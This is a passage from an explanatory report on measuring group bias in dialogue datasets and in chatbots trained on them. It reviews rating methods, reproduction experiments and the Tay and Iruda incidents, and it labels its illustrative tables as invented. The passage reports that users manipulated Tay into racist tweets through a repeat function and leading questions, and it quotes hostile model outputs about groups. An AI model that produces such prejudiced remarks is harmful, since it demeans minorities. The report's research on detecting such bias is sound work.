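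### A rating of a dataset isn't a rating of a chatbot

The overall grades describe the chatbots only if the datasets resemble what the chatbots would say. The Ubuntu and insurance datasets contain only human writing. The HR and restaurant datasets include a chatbot's replies, but the scores also count what users typed, so a rude user can make a polite chatbot look worse.

A chatbot trained on a dataset may also behave differently from the people in it, as Henderson and colleagues' Twitter model did with beam search. It could treat users unfairly in ways that no score of its training data would reveal. *Evaluating Chatbots to Promote Users' Trust* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an informal test from 2023 in which a student asked ChatGPT for the capitals of US states under different names. ChatGPT always gave the right capital, but when the name was common among African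 Americans, it also offered to talk about civil rights.

### From translation tests to causal ratings

The idea of rating AI systems for bias from outside came from an earlier test of translation services. Srivastava and Rossi (2018), in *Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services*, proposed a procedure with two steps:

1. Give the service unbiased input. If the output is biased, the service is "biased", the worst grade.
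2. Otherwise, give it biased input. If the output is now biased, the service is "data-sensitive biased". If not, it is "unbiased compensated", the best grade.

The researchers tested Google Translate and Yandex Translate with pairs of sentences such as "She is a Florist. He is a Gardener." Each service translated the sentences from English into one of eight languages and back, 1,920 translations in all. The unbiased input contained equal numbers of "he" and "she", and the biased input contained 90% of one pronoun and 10% of the other. The researchers then compared the pronouns in the output with these proportions using a chi-squared test, which checks whether differences in counts are larger than chance would explain.

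| Service | Biased | Data-sensitive biased | Unbiased compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Turkish, Italian | Russian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Arabic | Hindi |
| Yandex | Hindi | The other seven languages | None |

A service was rated biased overall if it was biased in even one language, so both services got the worst grade. This worst-case rule is much stricter than the 2020 voting rule, under which a high risk can disappear from the overall rating.

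The grades don't suit translation very well. If 90% of the people in a text are women, a correct translation should keep that proportion, but the service then gets only the middle grade. Google got the best grade for Hindi, where the pronoun doesn't distinguish "he" from "she" and the service had to guess. In one example, a male nurse and a female optician came back from Hindi as a female nurse and a male optician. There were still as many men as women, so a test that only counts pronouns would not detect the stereotype.

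The two steps make more sense for chatbots, which shouldn't copy the bias of the person they are talking to. A chatbot that gives biased replies to neutral input shows the instigator effect, and one that gives them only to biased input shows the yea-sayer effect.

Srivastava and Rossi also worked out when the grades of two services predict the grade of a system that runs them in sequence. If the second service compensates for bias, so does the whole system. If both are biased, the system needs a new test, because the biases might cancel out or add up. *Rating AI Systems for Bias to Promote Trustable Applications* extends this approach to chatbots made from several services.

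The group later studied what causes differences in a system's output. *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens* (2023) covers programs that score how positive or negative a text is. The test sentences vary in emotion words and in the gender and race of the person described. If the sentences about women contained sadder words, a system could score them as more negative without gender bias.

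The group's 2026 tool, which Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues describe in *ARC*, separates these possibilities. Let $T$ be the part of the input that the tester varies, such as the emotion word, $Z$ a protected attribute such as gender, and $O$ the outcome. The tool first checks whether outcomes differ significantly between groups. If $Z$ also influences $T$, the tool compares cases with the same value of $Z$ to estimate $p(O \mid do(T))$, the distribution of outcomes if the tester set $T$ directly. It then calculates how much this adjustment changes the estimated effect of $T$.

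The same reasoning would help with a dialogue dataset. Suppose replies about islanders are more hostile than average, but most come from threads about unpaid rent, where everyone is hostile. Comparing replies about islanders with replies about other tenants in those threads would show how much of the difference remains. A rater should report both the overall difference and the difference within those threads, because a dataset that mentions islanders mainly in hostile threads is still lopsided.

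The tool ranks the models by their scores and divides the ranking into as many grades as the user wants. The grades are therefore relative, so a poor model can get a good grade if the others are worse. The tool's four built-in tasks are credit decisions, sentiment analysis, recommending research teams and forecasting share prices. None involves dialogue datasets, though users can upload their own data.

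### The case for a simple, personal grade

Srivastava and colleagues argue that a chatbot's trustworthiness depends on the user. Someone learning English may care most about plain language, while someone booking a train may care most about keeping the journey private. The researchers expect a single grade to help users choose chatbots, developers test them, businesses price them and regulators set policy.

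Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services*, point out that buyers who can't see a system's code or training data must rely on the developer's documentation. A grade from an outsider at least gives them an assessment that is independent of the developer.

Lakkaraju's (2026) dissertation on the later methods, *Rating AI Models for Robustness through a Causal Lens*, reports user studies in which ratings made it easier to understand how a model behaves. This supports giving people a summary, but not necessarily the weights and cut-offs of the 2020 method. Srivastava and colleagues themselves suggest that numerical priorities could make the grade more precise and that a less condensed result could be easier to explain.

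Personal weighting suits someone choosing a chatbot for their own use better than someone buying a dataset. The dataset's bias will mostly affect the people who later use the chatbot, and they don't set the weights. A seller could also choose the user profile that gives the best rating. The HR dataset, for instance, is high-risk for privacy-oriented users but low-risk for the other three profiles. A dataset's grade for group bias should therefore be the same for every buyer.

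A grade doesn't explain individual cases, so *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)* (2025) combines causal ratings with explanations of single decisions. For a dataset, the simplest such explanation is the dialogue text itself.

### A fuller report on the same data

The abuse classifier flagged only 188 utterances in the four service datasets, 149 of them from Ubuntu. One person could read them all in an afternoon. The table below shows what a report on Ubuntu might look like if the rater read every flagged Ubuntu utterance and also checked 3,000 of the unflagged ones. The results of the human checks are invented.

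| Item | Entry for Ubuntu | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Text scored | 61,488 utterances from two months of support chat | Published |
| Flagged | 39 as hate speech, 110 as offensive language | Published |
| Confirmed as group bias | 30 of the 149 flagged utterances and none of 3,000 unflagged ones | Invented |
| Estimated prevalence | 0.05% to 0.15% | Calculated from the rows above |
| Gay people | At least 12 biased utterances among about 200 that mention them (6%) | Invented |
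| Women | At least 8 biased utterances among about 1,000 that mention them (0.8%) | Invented |
| Other groups | At least 10 biased utterances | Invented |
| Worst case | One user calls another a homophobic slur | Published |
| Tool error | About one flag in five is correct | Calculated from the invented checks |
| Grade | Low to medium, with cut-offs at 0.1% and 1% | Calculated |

The 30 confirmed utterances make up 0.05% of the dataset, which is the lower end of the range. The rater found no bias in 3,000 unflagged utterances, so we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of all unflagged utterances are biased. Adding this to the 0.05% puts the upper end at about 0.15%. If the rater checked 10,000 and still found none, the upper end would fall to about 0.08%, and the grade would be low.

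The rows for each group are the most important part of the report. In this example, at least 6% of the utterances that mention gay people are biased against them, even though the overall prevalence of about 0.1% sounds harmless. A developer could read those 200 utterances before deciding whether to use the dataset.

A buyer also needs to know how thoroughly anyone looked for bias. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) grades this separately. At level 1, nobody has considered bias. Level 2 requires developers to identify its main sources and measure at least one relevant aspect of it. At level 4, they systematically measure all known sources and estimate the resulting error. A dataset could then be rated "low risk, level 2", so the buyer would know that more thorough work might change the risk rating.

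Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration*, recommend exploring many measures of bias, some of them incompatible, before deciding which to act on. A report on a dialogue dataset should therefore also give separate results for hate speech, stereotypes and slanted wording, and identify the turns the tools scored.

### Dataset documentation and EU law

Dataset documentation provides information that a bias score can't. A datasheet explains why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains, how it was cleaned and which uses suit it. A data statement, designed for language data, describes the language varieties, the speakers, the annotators and the situation in which people spoke or wrote. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposes similar documents, including measures of bias, for trained models.

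Datasheets and data statements do not have to include a measured prevalence of bias, so a dataset can be well documented and still unrated. But the documentation helps readers interpret a rating. For example, if the data statement shows that many speakers use a dialect on which the classifier performs badly, a high false-alarm rate is more likely.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The Act doesn't prescribe a scoring tool or a maximum prevalence of bias.

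Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends on what it is used for. Article 10 would apply to one that ranks applicants, but probably not to one that tells new employees how to set up their email.

These duties don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date of the amendment that delayed them. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for the leasing industry, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

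The amendment also extends the legal basis for certain processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This makes some bias checks easier, because comparing how a dataset treats different groups may require knowing the speakers' ethnicity or religion, and data-protection law restricts the use of that information.

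## Testing whether a model trained on the dataset reproduces its bias

A dataset's bias rating is at best a prediction about the chatbots that developers will train on it. To test the prediction, a researcher has to train a model on the dataset and score the model's output for bias. That score alone can't show that the bias came from the dataset, because the model may have picked it up from other text, so the experiment needs several comparisons.

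### The design of the experiment

Suppose a developer wants to know whether conversations from a forum would make a chatbot hostile to islanders. The experiment has six steps:

1. Keep some conversations out of training, and score the replies that people wrote in them.
2. Give the openings of those conversations to an existing model, and score its replies with the same tool.
3. Fine-tune the model on the rest of the forum, and score its replies to the same openings.
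4. Delete the hostile replies about islanders from the training data, fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, and score that.
5. Fine-tune another fresh copy after deleting equally many replies at random.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with several random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

Here are some invented results:

| Text scored | Hostile replies about islanders |
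|---|---|
| People in the forum | 3.0% |
| Model before fine-tuning | 1.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on the whole forum | 2.8% |
| Model fine-tuned without the hostile replies | 1.2% |
| Model fine-tuned without equally many random replies | 2.7% |

The fine-tuned model's hostility rate of 2.8% is close to the forum's 3.0%, and the model was not that hostile to begin with, since its rate before fine-tuning was 1.0%. Deleting the hostile replies removes 1.6 points of the 1.8-point rise, so those replies account for most of it, rather than something else in the forum such as a generally angry tone. The random deletion rules out the smaller amount of training data as the reason for the drop.

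Using the same tool throughout prevents differences between tools from looking like differences between people and models, but the tool can still misjudge both. A model that imitates a forum's slang will trigger the same false positives as the forum's users, and the two scores will match because of the tool's errors. A person should therefore read some of the flagged replies behind every row.

With 1,000 replies from each model, the difference between 1.0% and 2.8% is about three times its standard error. Rarer content needs far larger samples. The researcher would need roughly 86,000 replies from each model to distinguish 0.5% from 0.6% reliably.

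Repeating the training matters most for narrow kinds of bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten copies of Pythia 410M, a small language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They used pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent, and counted how often each copy gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability. A result of 50% means no preference. On the CrowS-Pairs test, the overall result ranged only from 48.8% to 52.8% across the ten copies, but the result for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. A researcher who trained one model with a suspect source and one without it could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for an effect of the source.

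### Sampled replies and likeliest replies

In an early experiment of this type, in 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained the dialogue model HRED and VHRED, a variant with an added random component, on Twitter conversations. Each model replied to about 750,000 openings it had not seen in training, and the researchers scored the replies with the tools they had used on the data.

| Text scored | Hate speech | Offensive language | Slanted wording (0 to 3) |
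|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter conversations | 0.63% | 3.63% | 0.155 |
| HRED, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% | 0.20 |
| VHRED, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% | 0.216 |
| HRED, beam search | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.09 |
| VHRED, beam search | 0.06% | 0.48% | 0.144 |

Both models used hateful and offensive language about as often as people on Twitter with random sampling, but almost never with beam search.

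To see why, suppose a model gives the reply "I don't know" a probability of 2% and hateful replies a total of 0.6%, divided among 1,000 different wordings. Random sampling will produce a hateful reply about six times in 1,000. Beam search compares individual replies, and the average hateful one has a probability of only 0.0006%, so it chooses "I don't know" every time. The model can still produce the hateful replies, and a user can get one by steering the conversation until it becomes the most likely reply.

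Choosing the likeliest words can have the opposite effect on a common bias. If a model gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% after "The surgeon said", random sampling produces "he" 60% of the time, but always taking the likelier word produces it every time. Developers can also choose a setting in between, called the temperature $T$, which changes each word's probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

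A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the 60% probability of "he" rises to 69%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

In practice, the effect may be smaller than this arithmetic suggests. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the balance of men and women across occupations in Dolma, a large public training corpus, with the balance in the output of OLMo 7B, a base model trained on it. The two were strongly correlated. The method of choosing words made little difference to the base model's results, but it did affect those of the instruction-trained versions. A researcher should therefore sample at a temperature of 1 to find out what a model has learned, then repeat the test with the settings the chatbot will use.

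Henderson and colleagues' main experiment shows a resemblance between data and models, but it doesn't include a model trained on other text or one trained after the hateful tweets were deleted. In a separate experiment, they replaced one suspected source of bias, the word embeddings that many language models at the time started from. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent each word's meaning. Earlier programs had learned them from other text, and they contained gender stereotypes. The researchers trained one model on news text with ordinary embeddings and another with embeddings corrected for gender bias, then had both continue sentences that began with stereotypically male or female occupations.

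After male-stereotyped occupations, 75.5% of the gendered words were male in the model with ordinary embeddings and 74.4% in the model with corrected ones. After female-stereotyped occupations, the figures were 71.5% and 69.6%. Since the correction changed so little, most of the imbalance probably came from the news text or another part of the training.

### "We are" and "They are"

*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger set of experiments. Social psychologists have found that people tend to favour their own group and disparage others, even when the groups are arbitrary. The researchers looked for this tendency in 77 language models by having each one write 1,000 sentences beginning with "We are" and 1,000 beginning with "They are". A sentiment classifier then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

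The researchers call it ingroup solidarity if "We are" sentences are more often positive than "They are" sentences, and outgroup hostility if "They are" sentences are more often negative. They measure both with odds ratios. If a share $p$ of sentences is negative, the odds of a negative sentence are $p/(1-p)$, so a share of 20% gives odds of 0.25. The odds ratio for outgroup hostility is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{they}}/(1-p_{\text{they}})}{p_{\text{we}}/(1-p_{\text{we}})},$$

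and a value of 1 means no difference. The published ratios also take account of sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

The paper expresses an odds ratio of 6.5 as "550% more likely", which is easy to misread as 6.5 times the probability. If 10% of "We are" sentences are negative, their odds of being negative are 0.11. Multiplying by 6.5 gives odds of 0.72, which means 42% of "They are" sentences are negative, about four times the percentage for "We are". If 30% of "We are" sentences are negative, the same odds ratio means 74% of "They are" sentences are negative, about two and a half times the percentage for "We are".

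These are the pooled results of the three studies in the paper, converted to odds ratios:

| Text scored | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| Web text written by people | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models, plain prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models before fine-tuning | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models fine-tuned on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Chatbots in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.80 | 1.57 |
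| Users in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.86 | 2.58 |

**Study 1** compared models with human writing. Of the 56 models given only the words "We are" or "They are", 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Many chat models can't continue a bare phrase sensibly, so the researchers showed them a random sentence from the web and then asked them to write one. These models' odds ratios were mostly below 2. Across 13 model families, larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

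The human baseline came from four large collections of web text that developers commonly use for training. Of the models given the plain prompt, 44 did not differ significantly from the human average in solidarity, and 42 did not in hostility. These results don't prove that the models match the human average, but they are consistent with models learning the asymmetry from ordinary text. They don't establish the cause, because nobody changed the training text to test its effect.

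In Study 2, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned every model in the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats, in one pass through the data. The odds ratio for solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the odds ratio for hostility rose from 1.83 to 6.50. A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Republican tweets generated "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." The version fine-tuned on Democratic tweets generated "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

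Most of this bias was absent from the models before fine-tuning. To find out which tweets caused the increase, and whether any tweets about politics would have had the same effect, the researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on seven versions of the data. One version was complete, and the others lacked half or all of the positive sentences about "we", the negative sentences about "they", or both.

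Deleting all the sentences of both kinds reduced the two biases to about the level of the original model or below it, and solidarity almost disappeared. Deleting all the sentences of only one kind reduced them less. Deleting half made little difference, which is surprising. Removing half the negative sentences about "they" halves the odds that a sentence about "they" in the training data is negative, so a model that simply copied frequencies should show about half the odds ratio.

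One possible explanation is that the deletion missed many sentences, since the researchers chose what to delete with VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool, but scored the models' output with a different classifier. Another is that a model needs relatively few examples to learn the pattern. Either way, a developer can't assume that removing half the hostile content from a dataset will halve the hostility in the model's output.

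None of the seven versions had an equal number of sentences deleted at random, so the experiment can't rule out that the smaller amount of data explains the result. That explanation is probably wrong, though, because deleting half the sentences changed little.

**Study 3** looked for the same pattern in real conversations. The researchers found 25,395 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The published paper combines the two datasets, but the preprint, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), gives odds ratios for each:

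| Who wrote the sentences | Ingroup solidarity | Outgroup hostility |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| WildChat chatbots | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| LMSYS users | 1.55 | 3.08 |
| LMSYS chatbots | 1.92 | 1.78 |

In both datasets, users showed more outgroup hostility than chatbots, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is another reason to score users and chatbots separately. But the study can't show that chatbots reproduce their training data, because these conversations contain the models' output, not the data they were trained on. Some of the chatbots' hostility may also be a response to what users asked them to write.

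All three studies use sentiment as a proxy for unfairness, but a negative sentence isn't always unfair. "They are starving" is negative but may express sympathy, and "they" can also refer to shoes. One model's apology, "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience", counts as a negative sentence about its own group. Errors like these matter less when a model is given the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, since most of them affect both scores, than when people are compared with models, since the two may be writing about different things. Hu and colleagues tried ten other ways of classifying sentiment and got broadly similar results, so the findings are unlikely to depend on one classifier's quirks, but these methods still measure sentiment rather than fairness.

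Later studies found the asymmetry in other models. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) reports particularly strong negativity towards outgroups in Chinese base models, and less after instruction training. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traces the asymmetry to a small share of the internal connections in four GPT-2 and Llama models. Interfering with those connections reduced the bias but also substantially damaged the models' general language ability. Fine-tuning also changed which connections were involved, so a developer can't assume that a fix inside a model will survive further training.

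### Six online communities

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on tweets by supporters of the two main US parties. Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, used a wider range of conversations. They fine-tuned six copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a base model, each on a different dataset of 1.5 million to 2.8 million pairs of posts and comments. Four datasets came from Reddit: WallStreetBets (share trading), several cryptocurrency forums, posts mentioning COVID-19, and NoNewNormal, a forum opposed to pandemic restrictions that Reddit later banned. The other two came from ChristianChat, a Christian forum, and Ummah, a Muslim one.

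The researchers filled templates such as "What do you think about XYZ?" with words for 15 groups. Each model, including the original GPT-Neo, wrote 13,300 replies. VADER scored their sentiment from −1 for the most negative to 1 for the most positive. These are the averages for the three religious groups:

| Model | Christians | Jews | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.236 | 0.170 |
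| ChristianChat | 0.316 | 0.225 | 0.080 |
| Ummah | 0.174 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| NoNewNormal | 0.119 | −0.028 | −0.018 |
| COVID-19 posts | 0.012 | −0.015 | −0.013 |
| WallStreetBets | −0.059 | 0.078 | −0.066 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.196 | 0.227 | 0.158 |

GPT-Neo already had a gap of 0.130 between Christians and Muslims, so the NoNewNormal model's gap of 0.137 is little evidence about the forum. The gap grew to 0.236 in the ChristianChat model, so that forum's conversations seem to have added to it. In the Ummah model it shrank to 0.031. The NoNewNormal model's gap between Christians and Jews is 0.147, more than twice GPT-Neo's 0.064.

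The absolute scores are less informative, because people who discuss a disease write more negatively about everything. Wald and Pfahler therefore compare groups within each model rather than scores across models. The scoring of individual words still distorts some of these comparisons. VADER treats "poor" as negative and "rich" as positive, so a reply that repeats the question gets a worse score if the question is about poor people. The researchers suspect a similar fault in their toxicity classifier, which rates the word "gay" as severely toxic. In all seven models, average toxicity was highest for replies about homosexual people.

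Wald and Pfahler suggest measuring a dataset's bias through a model fine-tuned on it. A researcher can then prompt the model about any group without first finding every passage that mentions it. But this method assumes that the model reproduces the dataset's bias, which is what a reproduction experiment is meant to test. Wald and Pfahler did not score the six datasets directly, so their results show that different conversations produce different models, but not how closely each model matches its community. They also trained only one model per community, so small differences between models could be due to the random seed.

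### Changing a few words in the message

Templates are unlike most of what people write to a chatbot. In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020) started from real tweets and made counterfactual pairs by swapping words such as "he" and "she" or "dad" and "mom". For race, they swapped standard English words for ones they associated with African American English, such as "this" for "dis". They made 300,000 pairs of each kind.

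They tested two models trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. One wrote its own replies, and the other was a retrieval model that chose from 500,000 stored tweets. They then scored the replies with VADER and a classifier for offensive language.

| Model and swap | Offensive replies | Strongly negative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, male and female words | 36.8% and 40.1% | 0.71% and 1.15% |
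| Retrieval, male and female words | 21.1% and 23.8% | 1.86% and 1.96% |
| Generator, standard and African American English | 26.1% and 27.1% | 0.39% and 0.47% |
| Retrieval, standard and African American English | 12.4% and 16.4% | 1.38% and 1.54% |

The female and African American English versions got worse replies in every row. To check for chance, Liu and colleagues divided each difference between average scores by its standard error:

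$$Z = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{S_A^2/n + S_B^2/n}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is a version's average score, $S^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of pairs. A value beyond about ±2 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the generator's offensive replies to male and female words, $Z$ is −26.6. With so many pairs, however, even trivial differences become significant, so the size of the gap is more informative. Here it is 3.3 percentage points.

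Liu and colleagues describe the gender results as offensive replies to women, but changing "he" to "she" usually changes the person being discussed, not the person writing. The dialect swap comes closer to testing for bias against the writer, but it is imperfect because replacing "very good" with "supafly" in an otherwise standard English sentence may produce something nobody would write.

The retrieval model selected its replies from the same stored tweets for both versions of every message, so the gap must come from how it matched messages to replies. It had learned this matching from how people on Twitter answered each other.

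Since both versions of a message go to the same model, the pairs rule out differences of topic, but they can't show that the Twitter data caused the gap. To test this, Liu and colleagues retrained the generator after adding a swapped copy of every exchange that contained one of the listed words. The gender gap in offensive replies fell from 3.3 points to 1.5, and the dialect gap of 1.0 point was no longer significant. This is good evidence that the gaps came largely from the training data. The model was still about as offensive overall, and 36% to 37% of its replies in the gender test were offensive.

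Researchers can also use counterfactual pairs without generating any replies. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *REDDITBIAS*, collected stereotyped phrases from Reddit and made a second version of each by changing the group, so that a phrase calling Jews greedy became one calling Christians greedy. They then measured how unexpected each version was to DialoGPT. The measure, perplexity, is

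$$PP = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\Big)$$

for a phrase of $N$ words, and it is lower when the model finds the words more probable. If the stereotyped versions have significantly lower perplexity on average, the model has a stereotypical bias.

DialoGPT showed significant bias against Jews and Muslims, each compared with Christians. The difference for gender was in the stereotyped direction, and those for race and sexual orientation were in the opposite direction, but none of the three was significant. Barikeri and colleagues think the blocklist that DialoGPT's developers had used on the Reddit data explains these results. In their view, hostility about race and sexual orientation tends to contain offensive words, which the blocklist removed, while religious stereotypes are often politely worded.

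That is plausible, but testing it would require training DialoGPT without the blocklist. The researchers also had no other model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the religious bias came from Reddit. Each comparison used only 235 to 254 test phrases, too few to rule out smaller biases. People wrote the stereotyped phrases, while the researchers made the others by replacing words in them, so the edited phrases may be less probable simply because they sound less natural.

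Perplexity measures the model's probabilities directly, so testers don't have to choose between random sampling and beam search. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether users would ever see a biased reply.

### Training from scratch

Most of these experiments fine-tuned a model that had already learned from other text. Hu and colleagues did so because training many models from scratch would have cost too much. But fine-tuning comes last and concentrates on one kind of text, so that text may influence the model more than it would as a small part of a much larger training set. Two recent studies tested the larger training set directly and got different results.

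Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch on web text filtered to remove toxic content. They kept the amount of this text constant and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, up to 25% of the total. They trained each mixture twice with different random seeds. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 high-end processors, so experiments of this kind are now practical for small models.

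The models became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose from 0% to 20%. On prompts from ToxiGen, many of which target ethnic and sexual minorities or disabled people, the average toxicity score (from 0 to 100) was 41.4 with no 4chan and 49.5 with 10%. On more general prompts, it rose from 31.2 to 46.1. Because the clean text stayed the same, the change must come from the added posts. However, the result doesn't carry over directly to a finished assistant. After preference training with DPO, the model with 10% 4chan scored 27.5 on ToxiGen and the one with none scored 38.9, apparently because a model trained on more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of it, which later training can suppress.

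Yahia and colleagues examined the opposite change, removing conversations from a large training set. They compared models with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that other researchers had trained from scratch on different mixtures of text. One was trained on all of Dolma 1.7 and another on the same corpus without Reddit.

| Stereotype test | With Reddit | Without Reddit |
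|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| StereoSet | 61.0% | 60.4% |

Both differences are well within the margin of error of about two points either way, and smaller than the typical variation between seeds in the Pythia experiment. Removing Reddit brought the results for gender stereotypes closer to 50% on both tests. For race, one test improved and the other got worse. With only one model per mixture, these changes could be due to chance.

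This doesn't mean that the models' stereotypes have nothing to do with the data. Yahia and colleagues also counted how often words for groups occurred near stereotyped words in samples of the training text for OLMo 2 and Pythia. They used pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)},$$

which is positive if two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Where the text linked a group more strongly to the stereotyped word than to its opposite, the models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. The correlation appeared very early in training, while the models were still acquiring basic language skills, and it held after the researchers adjusted for word frequency and sentence length.

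Removing Reddit probably made so little difference because the rest of the web contains the same stereotypes. The abuse on 4chan, by contrast, was largely missing from the filtered text that Li and colleagues started with. The two studies also measured different things, and a model can prefer stereotyped sentences without writing anything toxic. A dialogue dataset's influence therefore depends on what else the model learns from. Adding a dataset with a high rating for hate speech to clean training text should make the base model more hostile, but removing a dataset full of common stereotypes from a large web corpus may have no effect.

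All these models are small or old by present standards. The removal experiment by Hu and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and Yahia and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion. The results are good evidence that models can learn group bias from conversation, but they are a poor guide to how much a current model would learn from a particular dataset. A developer who plans to fine-tune a current model can measure that by running the six steps on it, with the prompts and settings that the finished chatbot will use.

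## Tracing a deployed chatbot's hostile remarks to their source

In an experiment, the researcher knows what went into the model, but when a deployed chatbot insults a minority, outsiders may have only screenshots, and the company has a reason to blame its users. Microsoft's Tay and South Korea's Iruda are the usual examples of chatbots that learned prejudice from human conversation. The public record supports that description better for Iruda than for Tay, but it has large gaps in both cases.

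### Where a hostile remark can come from

There are four main possibilities, and an investigator with access to the system could test each one:

| Possible source | Test |
|---|---|
| The original conversations | Remove the hostile ones, retrain the system and ask again |
| What users taught the system after release | Put the same question to a copy saved on launch day |
| Users' leading questions | Ask about the same group in neutral words |
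| The way replies were chosen | Keep the data and change the selection method or the filter |

A leading question affects only the conversation in which a user asks it, while teaching changes the replies that other users get later.

A hostile remark can also depend on more than one cause. Suppose a chatbot insults islanders only when a user goads it, and does so because its training data contain such insults. Removing either the provocation or the insults in the data would have prevented the remark. Showing that users provoked a chatbot therefore doesn't rule out its training data as a cause.

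### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to imitate the casual speech of young Americans. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that the company had trained Tay on anonymised public data, with contributions from improvisational comedians. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, says that Microsoft also designed Tay to adapt to what individuals told it. Tay's hostile remarks could therefore have come from any of the four sources in the table, or from lines that staff had written by hand.

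Microsoft's chatbot Tay was soon posting racist tweets and denying the Holocaust. Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. The company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016) notes that Microsoft didn't disclose what the vulnerability was, and reports that users got some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written. Those tweets are not evidence of bias in the training data, since any chatbot with the same repeat function could have posted them, whatever it was trained on.

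Not all of Tay's hostile remarks were repeated at a user's request. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes its contradictory replies to the name of Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete. One called her a hero and another denied that she was a real woman, and nobody had asked Tay to repeat either. One would expect a system that imitates many people to contradict itself like this, but those people could have written their messages before or after the launch.

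Henderson and colleagues attribute the remarks to the data. They write that the slurs and racial biases "had been present in the content Tay was trained on", but they present no evidence of their own about that content. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), which they cite for this claim, describes Tay as learning from its interactions with Twitter users. If "the content Tay was trained on" includes those interactions, Henderson and colleagues and Microsoft largely agree. If it means the data Microsoft collected beforehand, nobody has published the evidence the claim needs. Microsoft said on its website that it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" the public data, but it never released the data for others to check.

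The order of events also doesn't show whether Tay learned its hostility from users. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay first parroted users and later generated its own inflammatory remarks. It may have learned from them. But if more hostile users arrived as the day went on, Tay would also have faced more leading questions, and it could have produced more hostile replies without learning anything.

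The public record supports the claim that users manipulated Tay and that some of its worst tweets repeated users' own words. It doesn't establish that Tay reproduced prejudice from a dataset that existed before its release, so Tay is poor evidence that a dataset's bias rating predicts a chatbot's behaviour.

### Iruda's borrowed sentences

The start-up Scatter Lab launched the chatbot Iruda, also called Lee Luda, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It had attracted more than 750,000 users when the company suspended it about 20 days later. The South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reports that Iruda made hostile remarks about gay and transgender people, black people, disabled people and the #MeToo movement.

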